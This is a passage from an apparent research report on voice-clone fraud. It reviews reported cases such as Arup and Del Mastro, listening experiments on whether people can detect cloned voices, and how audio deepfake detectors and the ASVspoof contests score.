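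A defence minister's voice is easy to clone or imitate because he often speaks in public. His position also made the story more believable, since a minister might be handling a hostage case and nobody would expect him to discuss it openly. Moratti could have tested the story by calling the ministry on its published number.

The evidence of synthetic media is stronger for the fraud against Arup, a British engineering group, in early 2024. Arup identified itself as the victim in May 2024 and confirmed that the criminals had used fake voices and images. An employee in Hong Kong had received a message about a confidential transaction and suspected a trick. The criminals then invited him to a video meeting, where the company's chief financial officer appeared to confirm the request, and he sent about $25 million. Il Post cites the case as a forerunner of the Fideuram fraud but describes the victim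 as a financial institution, not an engineering group.

Hong Kong police said that the criminals had probably prepared the fake video in advance from public footage and added synthetic voices. No one has published a comparable official finding for the Fideuram call, although the Hong Kong police did not release a forensic report that outsiders could check. Their finding makes the case a poor example of live cloning. A prepared video can't answer an unexpected question, so asking about something only the real officer knew might have exposed the fraud.

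The Arup employee was rightly suspicious at first, but a meeting with familiar faces persuaded him to pay. Although he had, in a sense, looked for confirmation, the criminals had set up the meeting, so it was not an independent check. He could have checked separately by calling the finance chief's usual number.

Many accounts of voice-clone fraud begin with a British energy company that lost €220,000 in March 2019. The Wall Street Journal reported the case that August, citing the company's insurer, Euler Hermes. The company's chief executive thought he was speaking to his superior at the German parent company when the caller told him to pay a Hungarian supplier within the hour. He recognised his superior's slight German accent and the melody of his voice.

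The evidence for a clone consisted of that recognition and the insurer's opinion. A fraud specialist at Euler Hermes believed that the criminals had used commercial software, and he had convincingly cloned his own voice with one such product. His test showed that the method was feasible, but it was not evidence that the criminals had used it. The call itself also gives reason to doubt that they used a clone, because the caller held a conversation, which in early 2019 would have required either fast live conversion or someone generating replies as they went along. A determined criminal with plenty of recordings might have managed that, but a human mimic with a German accent would have found the conversation much easier.

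The criminals called again to say that the parent company had reimbursed the money, and later called to ask for a second payment. By then the executive could see that no reimbursement had arrived, and the latest call came from an Austrian number. He refused to pay, although nothing about the voice had given the caller away. If he had called the parent company on its usual number before making the first payment, he probably would not have lost the €220,000.

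### A sobbing voice on the line

Deborah Del Mastro, a Navy veteran in San Francisco, received a call in May 2026 from a stranger who said he had kidnapped her adult daughter. Leib (2026), in *Woman loses thousands to scammer using suspected AI to mimic daughter's voice*, recounts the call from her interview on the television programme Good Morning America. The man said she needed to talk to someone, and she then heard what she took to be her daughter, sobbing and struggling to breathe: "I'm so sorry, Mom. I am so scared. I'm so sorry."

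The caller demanded $5,400, wired to several places in Mexico. Del Mastro paid before she phoned her daughter, who was safe at work.

The only public evidence for a clone is that Del Mastro recognized the voice. Leib mentions no recording or test, and the police were still investigating. The headline says "suspected AI", but a photo caption in the same article says that she lost the money in "an AI-generated kidnap scam". An anti-fraud campaigner explains in the article how easily criminals can copy a voice from a few seconds of audio, but she offers no evidence about this call.

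Del Mastro recalls the crying voice saying only eleven words. Sobbing hides much of what makes a voice individual, so a human accomplice could have sounded right to a terrified parent. It would hide flaws in a clone just as well. Without a recording, there is no good way to tell whether the voice was a person or a clone.

The caller had also told Del Mastro whose voice to expect before she heard it, and the threat of violence gave her a reason to act at once. "I totally, totally believed this guy had my daughter," she said. She eventually exposed the fraud by making her own phone call, and she would have done so before paying if she had been able to use another phone or ask someone else to call. A family code word might also have worked, although someone who believes her daughter is having a panic attack may not think to ask for it.

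Like the executive frauds, this type of call does not depend on cloning. Callers posing as relatives were already deceiving thousands of Americans at the time of the 2017 survey, before cloning was cheap.

### Why these cases became public

A fraud usually becomes news because the sum is large, the victim is well known or the method seems new. Each of these cases meets at least one of those conditions, and an AI voice helps make the method seem new. Many other frauds stay private. Intesa and Fideuram declined to comment even after Reuters had the details, and a smaller company that lost €50,000 to a similar call would have little reason to tell anyone.

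A collection of such cases therefore can't show how common voice-clone fraud is, whether it is growing, or what the typical loss is. Adding or removing the Fideuram case alone would greatly change any average. The €95 million that left Fideuram was worth about $108 million, more than three times the AI-related losses to business email compromise in all the FBI's complaints for 2025. Even the part still missing exceeds that total.

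The cases also don't show whether a cloned voice makes a fraud more likely to succeed. To find out, researchers would need data on attempts with and without clones, including failed ones, and most failed attempts leave no record beyond the call itself. The Fideuram criminals may have sent the same message to a dozen other chairmen who ignored it, or they may have spent months preparing for Molesini alone. The published facts fit both possibilities, which imply very different success rates.

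Blaming AI also suits several of the people who tell these stories. It makes a victim's mistake easier to understand, makes a bank's controls look less weak, and helps security companies sell their products. The explanation may still be true, but these interests are a reason to ask for evidence beyond the victim's memory.

The same selection affects what we can learn from the cases about prevention. In all five, someone could have called a known number and probably exposed the fraud before the first payment. But people who make that call in time rarely make the news, so the reported victims will always seem to be people who failed to check. We can't tell from their cases how often a frightened parent or a hurried finance director would manage to check. The reason to call back is that copying a person's voice does not give a criminal control of that person's phone.

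## Experiments on whether listeners can tell

Unlike Deborah Del Mastro and other fraud victims, researchers who run listening experiments know which voices are synthetic, so they can count how often people are wrong. Most ask listeners either whether a voice sounds human or whether it sounds like a particular person. A fraud succeeds only if the listener also believes the caller and does what the caller asks, and few experiments have measured whether listeners do.

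### Does the voice sound human?

An early large study, *Warning* (Mai, Bray and colleagues, 2023), recruited 529 people fluent in English or Mandarin. About half of them heard 20 clips one at a time and judged whether each was real. They correctly identified 73% of the synthetic clips and 68% of the real ones. The rest heard a real and a synthetic version of the same sentence together and picked out the fake 86% of the time, though someone on a phone call has no real version to compare.

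Mai and colleagues used a synthesiser that was already dated. It had learned each language from recordings of a single woman, so the results may not carry over to clones made from a short sample. The fakes did contain audible flaws. When the researchers averaged many listeners' answers for each clip, the AUC rose from about 0.75 to about 0.95, but a person taking a call has only their own judgement.

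Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, tested a wider range of voices. They cloned the voices of 220 Americans with a commercial service, ElevenLabs, and played 300 listeners 40 short clips each, half of them cloned. Listeners identified 60.8% of the clones as AI and 67.4% of the real voices as real, where guessing would give 50%.

Clones did even better in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025). Fifty British listeners heard 40 real voices and 40 ElevenLabs clones, each made from about four minutes of speech. They judged 58% of the clones to be human, and only 62% of the real voices. The researchers had removed breaths from all the clips and chosen readings without stumbles, which may have made the real speakers sound less human than usual.

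### Telling voices apart or distrusting them all

A listener can identify most clones just by distrusting every voice. Suppose Ben, Carla and Dana each hear 100 clones and 100 real voices. Ben trusts most of the voices, Carla suspects most of them, and Dana can hear some difference between the clones and the real voices.

| Listener | Clones called fake | Real voices called fake | Correct overall |
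|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | 20 | 20 | 50% |
| Carla | 80 | 80 | 50% |
| Dana | 70 | 30 | 70% |

Carla catches more clones than Dana, but she flags real voices just as often, so her answers contain no information. Psychologists call the ability to tell the two apart sensitivity, and a habit of favouring one answer response bias. They usually measure sensitivity with d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(share of clones called fake) − z(share of real voices called fake)

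The function z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 70% becomes 0.52 and 80% becomes 0.84. Ben and Carla both have a d′ of 0, and Dana's is 0.52 − (−0.52), or about 1.05.

This distinction affects how to read the largest real-or-fake study, *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026), which collected 35,532 judgements from 1,768 people who played an online game with speech from 138 synthesisers. A similar game in 2021 had 472 players and 13 synthesisers. Between the two, accuracy on synthetic speech barely changed, but accuracy on real speech fell from 72.7% to 64.1%. Müller and Choong conclude that people are no worse at hearing the flaws in synthetic speech but have become more suspicious of real recordings.

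| Experiment | Synthetic speech called fake | Real speech called fake | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Choong, 2021 game | 73% | 27% | 1.21 |
| Mai and colleagues, single clips | 73% | 32% | 1.07 |
| Barrington and colleagues | 61% | 33% | 0.73 |
| Lavan and colleagues, clones | 42% | 38% | 0.10 |
| Müller and Choong, 2026 game | 71% | 36% | 0.92 |

Lavan and colleagues calculated their own d′, and the other values follow from the published percentages. The values suggest that the players' sensitivity fell too, because extra suspicion alone would have led them to catch more fakes. At the 2021 level of sensitivity, people who flagged 36% of real recordings should have flagged about 80% of the synthetic ones, but the 2026 players flagged only 71%.

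Neither change is certain, because both the clips and the players changed. The 2026 game took some of its real recordings from collections that did not exist in 2021, and those recordings may have sounded stranger. It also used many more synthesisers, including old ones that are easy to spot. Players detected 75.4% of the speech from an older family of models and 61.3% of the speech from commercial systems. The second figure is almost the same as in the experiment by Barrington and colleagues.

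Lavan and colleagues found direct evidence that the surrounding clips affect how people judge real voices. They mixed the same 40 real recordings with different synthetic ones. Listeners called 81% of the real voices human when the others were AI voices that imitated nobody, 62% when the others were clones, and 72% when the others were a mix of both. Measured accuracy on real speech therefore depends partly on which fakes the researchers chose.

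Whether listeners can tell probably also depends on whether they have been warned. The listeners in all these experiments knew that some voices were synthetic, so a clone may well go unnoticed more often on an ordinary call.

### Sixteen scam calls

*Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 22 listeners could tell human voices from synthetic ones in scam messages. Two American men and two synthetic voices read four scripts, including a bank warning and a lottery win, in calm and urgent versions. This produced 16 clips of 10 to 15 seconds, half of them synthetic. The listeners answered correctly only 37.5% of the time, which the researchers describe as worse than guessing.

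Comparing the listeners' accuracy with 50% is unfair because they could also answer "unsure", which the researchers counted as wrong. The published results for each clip imply that between 10% and 21% of answers were "unsure". Without those answers, accuracy was between 42% and 47%. The small number of voices in the test could explain the remaining shortfall, because one human reader who sounded flat would mislead listeners on several clips.

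Bhatti and colleagues also report a d′ of about zero, which better describes the results. Most listeners mistook six of the eight synthetic clips for human, and the most common answer for five of the eight human clips was "AI". Nearly half the listeners were still "very confident" in at least five of their answers.

The synthetic voices in this study were generic, so the result does not show how well people recognise a clone of someone they know. It is more relevant to a stranger claiming to be from a bank. Generic voices were far easier to detect than clones in the experiment by Lavan and colleagues, so the difficulty listeners had in this study may be specific to its scripts and speakers.

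### Does it sound like the same person?

Because a voice can sound human without sounding like a particular person, Barrington and colleagues separately tested whether clones sound like the people they copy. They used another 304 listeners, who did not know that any of the voices were synthetic. Each listener heard two clips with different words and judged whether the same person was speaking in both. When one clip was a real voice and the other was its clone, the typical listener answered "same person" 83% of the time.

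*VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, 2026), a much larger study, seems to contradict this. It gathered 124,876 judgements from 1,290 listeners on the voices of 100 public figures. Listeners judged a clone and a real recording of the same speaker to be the same person in only 59% of responses. Most of the study's judgements concerned artificial blends of two voices, and the 59% is based on 4,024 judgements.

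The two results are compatible, as the answers for real recordings help to show:

| Pair of clips | "Same person", Barrington and colleagues (median listener) | "Same person", Tang and Groh (all responses) |
|---|---|---|
| Two real clips of one person | 100% | 69% |
| A real clip and a clone of that person | 83% | 59% |
| Real clips of two similar people | 11% | 26% |

Tang and Groh's listeners mistook even two genuine recordings of one person for different people 31% of the time. When one recording was a clone, the rate rose by only ten percentage points, compared with a gap of 17 points in the earlier study. The two studies summarise the answers differently, so the gaps are not exactly comparable, but there is no sign in them that the clones in *VIPBench* were worse than the earlier ones.

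Much of the difference probably comes from the recordings. Barrington and colleagues used volunteers who had answered one set of prompts through the same web application, so two clips of one person were similar in sound and style. Tang and Groh took their clips from different interviews and podcasts, where a speaker's mood, microphone and manner can change. When they played listeners two segments of a single recording, the share of "different" responses fell to 9%.

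The choice of speakers and synthesiser may also matter. Tang and Groh cloned celebrities with Cartesia's Sonic 3, while Barrington and colleagues cloned members of the public with ElevenLabs. In *Acoustic and Perceptual Differences Between Standard and Accented Speech* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), 67 Mandarin speakers compared 40 people's voices with clones made by three systems. They generally rated ElevenLabs clones as less similar to the originals than clones from the other two, and gave lower ratings to clones of people with strong regional accents.

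Yang and colleagues excluded listeners who came from the same region as the accented speakers, although these listeners might be the most likely to notice a wrong accent. A fraudster who clones someone with a strong accent could therefore find it harder to fool that person's family than these ratings suggest. *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026) cites further experiments with cloned voices in which differences in accent affected whether people thought two recordings were of the same speaker.

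*The Voiceprint Fallacy* also attributes Barrington and colleagues' figures of 80% and 60% to the same listeners, but the figures came from two separate groups. Nobody asked the people who accepted a clone's identity whether the voice might be synthetic. Some might have said it sounded like the right person and also like a machine.

### The cues people use

Listeners usually have reasons for their answers, but those reasons don't reliably show whether the answers are right. In *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?*, Gohsen, Libera and colleagues (2026) reviewed 12 earlier studies and sorted the cues listeners had reported into four groups: flaws in the recording, inflection, pronunciation and rhythm. Mai and colleagues found that people cited the same features, such as pauses and intonation, whether they were right or wrong.

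In Bhatti and colleagues' study, listeners treated "um", pauses and audible breathing as signs of a human speaker. The researchers had written the same hesitations into the scripts for the human and synthetic voices, so listeners could not use them to tell the voices apart. Listeners also called some real speakers synthetic because they sounded monotonous or "too flawless".

Background noise is just as unreliable a cue. Barrington and colleagues' participants mentioned it 79 times, but it had no significant effect on performance. The most accurate listeners more often mentioned the pace of speech. Every listener correctly judged the same six clips. All six were real, and most were unscripted, with mouth clicks, hesitations and some noise. Such sounds may sometimes help people recognise a real voice, but their absence does not show that a voice is fake.

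Longer and less scripted clips were somewhat easier to judge. In a follow-up with 30 listeners and 25 clips, median accuracy was 57% on scripted speech and 77% on unscripted speech. Barrington and colleagues suggest asking a suspicious caller open questions to prolong the conversation. But they made their clones with text-to-speech and did not test live voice conversion, which might be harder to detect in such a conversation.

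### Practice and training

Mai and colleagues gave half of their participants five examples of synthetic speech before the test, which raised their confidence-weighted accuracy score by less than four percentage points. Replaying the clips or spending longer on the task made almost no difference.

Players of Müller and Choong's game learned the right answer after every clip. Accuracy was 67% in the first five rounds and 71% among people who had played more than 15, and it levelled off after about 20. Some of the gain may have come from weaker players giving up, since only 136 of the 1,768 players were still playing by round 50.

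*Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* (2026) found that brief training changed how listeners' brains responded to synthetic speech but did not improve their judgements. The researchers hope that more specialised training could teach people to use the differences their brains already register. Sun and colleagues describe a more encouraging experiment from 2024, in which undergraduates learned cues such as pitch, pauses and breath. Afterwards, the students answered "unsure" less often and correctly judged more of the clips that had puzzled them.

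General security courses may not help. In the scam-call experiment, participants who had taken one got 9.6 of the 16 clips wrong on average, compared with 10 for the whole group. Training can also make people more suspicious without making them more discerning. Mai and colleagues cite an experiment with synthetic faces in which training helped people spot the fakes but also led them to reject more genuine photographs. A parent with that kind of suspicion might hang up on a child who really needed help.

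### A parent hearing a child

Distress scams depend on a voice the victim knows well, but most listening experiments use strangers' voices. *VIPBench* used famous speakers, and listeners failed to pick the speaker's name from four options in 78% of trials.

Gohsen and colleagues' review includes one study of a voice that people knew in everyday life. Barnekow and colleagues cloned a university professor's voice and tested the clone on 102 participants who were familiar with the real voice. The participants recognised the clone as fake in only 37% of cases. They could choose from five answers, including "no idea", so 50% is again the wrong benchmark. The study suggests that knowing a voice doesn't reliably protect listeners, but it covered only one speaker, and students may know a professor's lecturing voice much better than how the professor sounds on the phone.

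Knowing the speaker could make a listener better or worse at detecting a clone. Tang and Groh cite research showing that people who know a speaker are better at recognising that person across different recordings. A mother may therefore notice that a clone's phrasing is wrong, or she may attribute the difference to a cold, a bad line or fear. The published experiments do not show which is more common.

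The closest large body of evidence concerns politicians. *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video* (Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2024) reports five experiments with 2,215 people. Participants found it harder to identify fake speeches when the audio came from text-to-speech than when a voice actor had recorded it. This gives some support to the idea that cloning is more useful to a fraudster than mimicry, at least for famous voices, although voters know a politician's public manner and have probably never heard the politician cry.

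Evidence on older listeners is also thin. Age made no significant difference in Barrington and colleagues' study, whose participants were as old as 77 but averaged 35. It made little difference in the 2026 game either, although the published comparison stops at age 49. Older players had done worse in 2021. Only six of the *VIPBench* listeners who gave their age were 65 or older, and Lavan and colleagues excluded anyone over 65 or with hearing difficulties. These studies can't show how well an 80-year-old with hearing loss would do.

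The main studies also played their clips over the internet rather than a telephone line. A phone call can remove some of the sounds that reveal a synthesiser and some that make a person recognisable. Researchers need to test its overall effect on listeners directly, because they cannot infer it from results with clean clips or from the scores of automatic detectors.

None of these experiments reproduced the fear caused by a call like Del Mastro's. Gohsen and colleagues asked 30 people to judge cloned newsreaders' voices while remembering the previous item in a sequence, a much milder burden than hearing that someone has kidnapped your daughter. This distraction did not generally reduce their accuracy, and watching related news footage improved it.

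### Does the listener act?

Bhatti and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Tu and colleagues in which people often went along with scam calls even after expressing suspicion. If that also holds for cloned voices, how accurately people tell real voices from fake ones is a poor measure of who would lose money. Some may doubt the voice but still pay because the risk of ignoring the call seems worse.

Some simulated calls measure only what people say they would do. In *SCRIPTMIND* (2026), participants sat in a conference room and watched a five-part video of a staged scam call, with the caller's words also shown on screen. They reported whether they thought the call was a scam and whether they would hang up. Two of the three groups also received AI-generated warnings. The design can test whether warnings change people's intentions, but participants had no money at stake and no caller to answer.

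Controlled experiments with ViKing, a system that Figueiredo and colleagues built in 2025, come closer to measuring compliance. ViKing combined a language model with synthetic speech and a telephone connection, and it obtained sensitive information from participants "at substantial rates", according to Bhatti and colleagues. The experiments show that a synthetic caller can persuade people to disclose information, but not how much a familiar voice would add.

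To measure that, researchers would have to randomly assign people to hear the same request in either a clone of a relative's voice or a stranger's voice, and count how many complied. There appears to be no published experiment of this kind with parents and children. Staging a false emergency would be hard to justify ethically, but researchers could test a harmless request among families who had agreed to receive an unannounced call in the following months.

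## How detectors work and how they score on familiar synthesisers

A good detector is far more accurate than a human listener on recordings similar to its training data. It can measure details that people barely hear, and its developers train it on thousands or millions of clips labelled real or synthetic. Its accuracy on a new clip depends heavily on how closely that clip resembles the training data.

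### From audio to a verdict

Sahidullah, Delgado and colleagues (2019), in *Introduction to Voice Presentation Attack Detection and Recent Advances*, describe the classic design. The software cuts the audio into short frames and computes features for each one, such as the energy in each frequency band. A classifier then compares these features with two statistical models, one built from real speech and one from synthetic speech, and gives the clip a score:

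score = log p(features | real) − log p(features | synthetic)

Here p is the probability that each model assigns to the clip's features. If the features are 20 times as probable under the synthetic model, the score is log(1/20), or about −3. If both models fit equally well, the score is 0. Low scores are suspicious here, unlike in the earlier example with scores from 0 to 100.

Finally, the detector compares the score with a threshold, which its developers choose using labelled clips they have set aside. Newer detectors replace the two models with a single neural network.

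### Three generations of detectors

Early detectors used features that engineers designed by hand. One common set, linear frequency cepstral coefficients, summarises the energy in evenly spaced frequency bands as a short list of numbers for each frame. Speech software more often spaces the bands to match human hearing, with fine detail at low frequencies and little at high ones. Even spacing keeps more detail at high frequencies, where a synthesiser can leave flaws that listeners hardly notice.

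These features worked because older synthesisers described each moment of speech with a few parameters and rebuilt the sound from those, which lost fine detail. Converted speech also changed too little from one frame to the next. Sahidullah and colleagues cite a detector that measured only the average difference between consecutive frames and still achieved an EER below 3%. The underlying problem persists because, as Sun and colleagues explain, a model trained to minimise its average error tends towards average speech and smooths away some of what makes a voice individual.

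The next generation of detectors used neural networks that learn their own features. AASIST, which missed nearly all the Qwen3-TTS clones in the test by Baroudi and colleagues, takes in four seconds of raw audio as 64,000 numbers. Its first layers turn the waveform into a map of frequency and time (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2024, *ASVspoof 5*). Later layers relate patterns across frequency ranges and moments, and the last layer produces the score.

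Such a network can pick up traces that no engineer thought to measure. Many synthesisers build a waveform by repeatedly expanding a coarse signal into a finer one, applying the same calculation at regular intervals. Singh, Nair and colleagues of the detection company UncovAI explain in *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* (2026) that this can leave faint periodic patterns at high frequencies. It can also make the phase, meaning the way the component waves line up, unnaturally regular.

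Most of the strongest current detectors are built on a large speech model pretrained on unlabelled audio. XLS-R, for example, was trained on 436,000 hours of speech in many languages to identify the hidden parts of a recording from several candidates. This training needs no labels, so it could use far more speech than any collection of fakes contains. To turn such a model into a detector, developers add a small classifier and continue training on clips labelled real or fake. The detailed representation of human speech learned in pretraining probably helps the detector notice flaws that do not appear in the labelled clips.

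Synthesisers that generate audio tokens leave traces of their own. The codec's fixed codebook only approximates each frame of sound, and some of the error remains in the output. Maya1, which Singh and colleagues tested, predicts tokens at three speeds, with slow tokens for rhythm and fast ones for fine detail, and these layers can become slightly misaligned in time. Singh and colleagues concede that the traces left by the newest synthesisers are poorly understood and largely unmeasured.

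It is also hard to know which traces a particular network relies on. In *Benchmarking Neural Defend ARCAS 290M*, Selvarajan, Verma and colleagues (2026) tested their own company's detector on recordings in which editing software had replaced a single word with synthetic speech. When the rest of the recording was untouched, the detector flagged 31% of the files from one editor and 37% from another. When the whole file had also passed through the editor's codec, it flagged 100%. The detector was evidently responding to the codec's traces throughout the file rather than to the synthetic word.

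### The ASVspoof contests

The longest public record of detector accuracy comes from the ASVspoof contests. The organisers give each team labelled clips for training and an unlabelled test set, then compare the teams' scores with the correct labels. The newest of the five editions dates from 2024, before Qwen3-TTS or ZONOS3-Mini existed.

| Edition | What was new in the attacks | Speech | Main measure | Best EER |
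|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Ten synthesisers, five of them absent from the training data | 106 speakers, high-quality microphone | Average of the EERs for each synthesiser | 1.21% |
| 2017 | Replayed recordings only | Volunteers' phones and tablets | One EER for all clips | 6.73% |
| 2019 | First neural synthesisers, plus simulated replay | About 100 speakers, studio quality | Tandem detection cost | 0.22%* |
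| 2021 | Telephone transmission, compression and more varied synthesisers | Mostly the same studio source | Tandem detection cost, with EER for detectors working alone | 0.82%* |
| ASVspoof 5 (2024) | Zero-shot cloning and attacks designed to mislead detectors | Almost 2,000 speakers, own equipment | Detection cost | 8.61% or 2.59%, depending on the training rules |

*Both results come from later research that Singh and colleagues cite, not from contest entries. They are for synthetic speech sent directly into a verification system, without being replayed through a loudspeaker.

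The first ASVspoof contest, in 2015, showed how much familiarity matters. The winning detector had an average equal error rate (EER) of 0.41% on the five synthesisers in its training data and 2.01% on the other five. The fourth-placed team's detector had a lower EER on the familiar synthesisers, 0.003%, but a higher one on the unfamiliar ones, 5.23%. Wu, Kinnunen and colleagues, who organised the contest, concluded in *ASVspoof 2015* (2015) that the problem was far from solved.

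The 2017 results are weak evidence about detecting cloned speech, because a replayed recording contains the victim's real voice. The detector has to find traces of a loudspeaker and a second microphone rather than traces of a synthesiser.

The third ASVspoof contest combined synthetic and replayed speech and introduced the tandem detection cost (*ASVspoof 2019*, 2019). Nautsch, Wang and colleagues (2021), in a later paper also called *ASVspoof 2019*, found that a few attacks or recording environments accounted for much of the error. A detector can therefore score well overall and still miss almost all speech from a particular synthesiser.

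ASVspoof 5 replaced the studio recordings with audiobook readings that volunteers had made at home. The test used 16 attacks, none of them in the training or development data, and passed many clips through phone or internet compression. Teams could either train only on the organisers' data or also use outside data and pre-trained models. One team entered both categories. Its EER was 14.33% under the stricter rules and 2.59% under the looser ones, the best result of the contest.

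Older synthesisers were sometimes harder to detect than newer ones. Under the strict rules, the hardest attack was MaryTTS, an old type of system that joins snippets of recorded speech, while two of the easiest were modern zero-shot systems. The snippets lack many of the traces that neural synthesisers leave, and the training set contained no system of this kind. For detectors built on pre-trained models, however, MaryTTS was among the easiest attacks to detect.

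### A good EER with a useless threshold

ASVspoof 5 also changed how the organisers ranked detectors. Besides the problem of its after-the-fact threshold, Wang and colleagues object that the EER treats misses and false alarms as equally harmful. They ranked the entries by a detection cost instead:

cost = 1.9 × false-alarm rate + miss rate

The weight of 1.9 comes from two assumptions. The organisers supposed that 5% of clips are synthetic, which makes real clips 19 times as common, and that accepting a synthetic clip does ten times as much harm as rejecting a real one. False alarms therefore get a weight of 19/10. (The contest papers use "miss" and "false alarm" the other way round.)

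A detector that accepts every clip as real has a cost of 1. The winning entry had a cost of 0.075 at its ideal threshold. The organisers also calculated the cost at a threshold fixed beforehand, where the same entry's cost was exactly 1 because it accepted every clip. Its scores ran from 0 to 1, so they were all above the fixed threshold, which was −0.64 on the logarithmic scale described above. The third-placed entry had a slightly worse EER, 3.42%, but its cost at the fixed threshold was only 0.14.

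The winner's problem was easy to correct. In a second paper, *ASVspoof 5*, Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2026) removed most of the excess cost by converting the detector's scores to the logarithmic scale. But someone who installed the detector because of its 2.59% EER and used the fixed threshold would have caught no clones.

### Why scores from different editions do not compare

The contest results can't be compared directly, because the speech, synthesisers, training rules and measures all changed between contests. They therefore don't show whether detectors improved over time, and the higher error rates in 2024 don't mean that detectors were falling behind.

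The public leaderboard Speech-DF-Arena runs the same detectors on many collections, which shows how the test set affects their scores. AASIST has an EER of 0.83% on the 2019 test, 11.5% and 21.1% on two of the 2021 tests, and 35.5% on ASVspoof 5. SpeakSure, a newer commercial detector, has an EER below 0.1% on the 2019 and 2021 tests but 12.9% on ASVspoof 5.

A test seems to be hard for a detector mainly when it differs from the detector's training data, even if its synthesisers are obsolete. Wang and colleagues ran four of the five best ASVspoof 5 entries on older material. The entries had EERs of 3.3% to 4.3% on a sample from their own contest, but 10.4% to 12.3% on clips from 2015 and 16.3% to 26.6% on clips from 2019. This is evidence that the contest has not simply become harder with each edition.

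A detector's score also depends on how organisers combine results. The 2015 contest calculated an EER for each synthesiser, using the ideal threshold for each, and averaged them. The 2017 contest pooled all the clips, which allows only one threshold and usually gives a higher error rate. On the leaderboard, a detector from the company Whispeak has an average EER of 3.0% across 14 tests, but a pooled EER of 8.1%.

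### Teffic-Audio, a strong detector of 2026

*Teffic-Audio* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector with a pooled EER of 1.45% on those 14 tests, the lowest of any public system on the leaderboard at the time. Its design is ordinary. A pre-trained speech model, w2v-BERT 2.0, turns the audio into a list of numbers for each moment. A pooling layer combines these lists into one for the whole clip, giving some moments more weight than others. A small classifier then converts the combined list into a probability that the clip is synthetic.

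The training data are more unusual. Lin and colleagues combined 14 public collections of fakes, totalling about 4.6 million synthetic clips, with about 2.5 million real clips, most of them from ordinary speech collections made for other purposes. One collection supplied half of the synthetic clips and would have dominated a random mix, so each round of training used 1,000 clips from each labelled synthesiser and as many real clips in total.

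The software also distorted about half of the training clips with noise, echo, music, compression or missing fragments of sound. Lin and colleagues measured how much each part of this recipe helped:

| Training recipe | Pooled EER, 14 tests | EER on ASVspoof 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Collections of fakes mixed at random | 7.2% | 19.7% |
| Balanced sampling added | 6.5% | 17.8% |
| Extra real speech added | 5.4% | 13.6% |
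| Varied distortions added | 1.5% | 1.4% |

The distortions made by far the largest difference. They included MP3, Opus, Speex, AAC and the neural codec EnCodec, all of which the ASVspoof 5 organisers had also applied to their test clips. Much of the earlier error on ASVspoof 5 therefore probably came from compression rather than unfamiliar synthesisers. This overlap also means that the test's sound conditions were no longer new to the detector.

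The pre-trained model also mattered. When Lin and colleagues used their full recipe to train AASIST, which is about 2,000 times smaller, its pooled EER was 15.7%, less than half the published version's 32.8%. But its EER on the 2019 test rose from 0.8% to 16.2%, so the published version's excellent score on that test seems to have depended on specialising in 2019 speech.

Ten of the 14 tests come from collections or contests that also supplied training data for Teffic-Audio. Lin and colleagues acknowledge the overlap but point out that many of these tests use different synthesisers or sound conditions from the matching training sets. The results on the ten vary widely:

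| Test | What it contains | EER |
|---|---|---|
| LibriSeVoc | Real speech rebuilt by vocoders | 0.00% |
| DFADD | Recent text-to-speech systems | 0.00% |
| ASVspoof 2019 | Early neural synthesisers | 0.24% |
| ADD 2023, two rounds | Chinese contest | 0.36% and 1.84% |
| CodecFake | Speech rebuilt by neural codecs | 0.75% |
| ADD 2022, track 3 | Chinese contest | 0.84% |
| FakeOrReal | Older text-to-speech systems | 0.97% |
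| ASVspoof 5 | Mixed synthesisers and compression | 1.41% |
| ADD 2022, track 1 | Chinese contest | 7.03% |

Training on related clips did not guarantee a low error rate, as the last row shows. But the detector's EER was only 0.25% on SONAR, a collection absent from its training data.

By November 2026 the best published EER on ASVspoof 5 was 0.14%, which Selvarajan and colleagues report for ARCAS 290M. That is about one-eighteenth of the contest's best. At its normal threshold, which is a more informative test, the detector made 302 misses and 219 false alarms among 680,774 clips. Nearly half of the misses came from one synthesiser, YourTTS, which had also been the hardest for the best contest entries.

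The company states that it did not fine-tune the detector for any benchmark. The detector could still have encountered similar material, because the ASVspoof 5 training set and several of the synthesisers in the test are public.

### What a near-zero score leaves untested

Teffic-Audio has an EER of 0% on LibriSeVoc, but it might need a different threshold for other speech, and it may distinguish real from synthetic speech by something other than what its developers intended.

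A detector can learn any consistent difference between the real and synthetic clips in a collection. Suppose the real clips begin with half a second of room noise, because a person pressed "record" and then started to speak, while the synthetic clips begin immediately with speech. A detector could then achieve an excellent score by measuring the opening pause, but this would not help it detect a cloned voice on a telephone call already under way.

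This happened with real benchmarks. *Assessing the Impact of Speaker Identity in Speech Spoofing Detection* (2026) uses subsets of the 2021 contest from which the organisers had removed the non-speech segments, and cites earlier work showing that these subsets are harder than the standard tests. Some of the success on the standard tests must therefore have come from the silences. For ASVspoof 5, the organisers trimmed the silence from the beginning and end of every test clip.

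If all the real clips come from one microphone or file type and all the fakes from another, a detector may likewise learn to recognise the microphone or format instead of synthetic speech. Selvarajan and colleagues had two collections that contained only fakes, and they did not add real speech from elsewhere because differences in recording and format would have confounded the results. They could therefore report how many fakes the detector caught in those collections, but not how often it would mistake real speech for fake.

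Researchers disagree about whether real speech compressed with a neural codec counts as synthetic. ASVspoof 5 treats it as real, while CodecFake+, a collection that Selvarajan and colleagues also used, labels it as fake. A detector that learns to flag codec traces could do well on CodecFake+ and then raise false alarms on genuine calls if telephone apps adopt similar compression. ARCAS correctly classified 99.8% of the ASVspoof 5 clips compressed with EnCodec. Wang and colleagues nevertheless warn that codec traces may no longer be a reliable sign of a fake and that the definition of synthetic speech needs to be reconsidered.

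ASVspoof 5 also covers a narrower range of speech than its many voices and microphones suggest, because its real clips are all audiobook readings. A detector could classify every one of them correctly and still misclassify a bank customer who hesitates, coughs and talks over a television. The fakes are fixed recordings, whereas a fraudster can change synthesiser after a failed call.

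## How detectors do on unfamiliar voices, languages and phone lines

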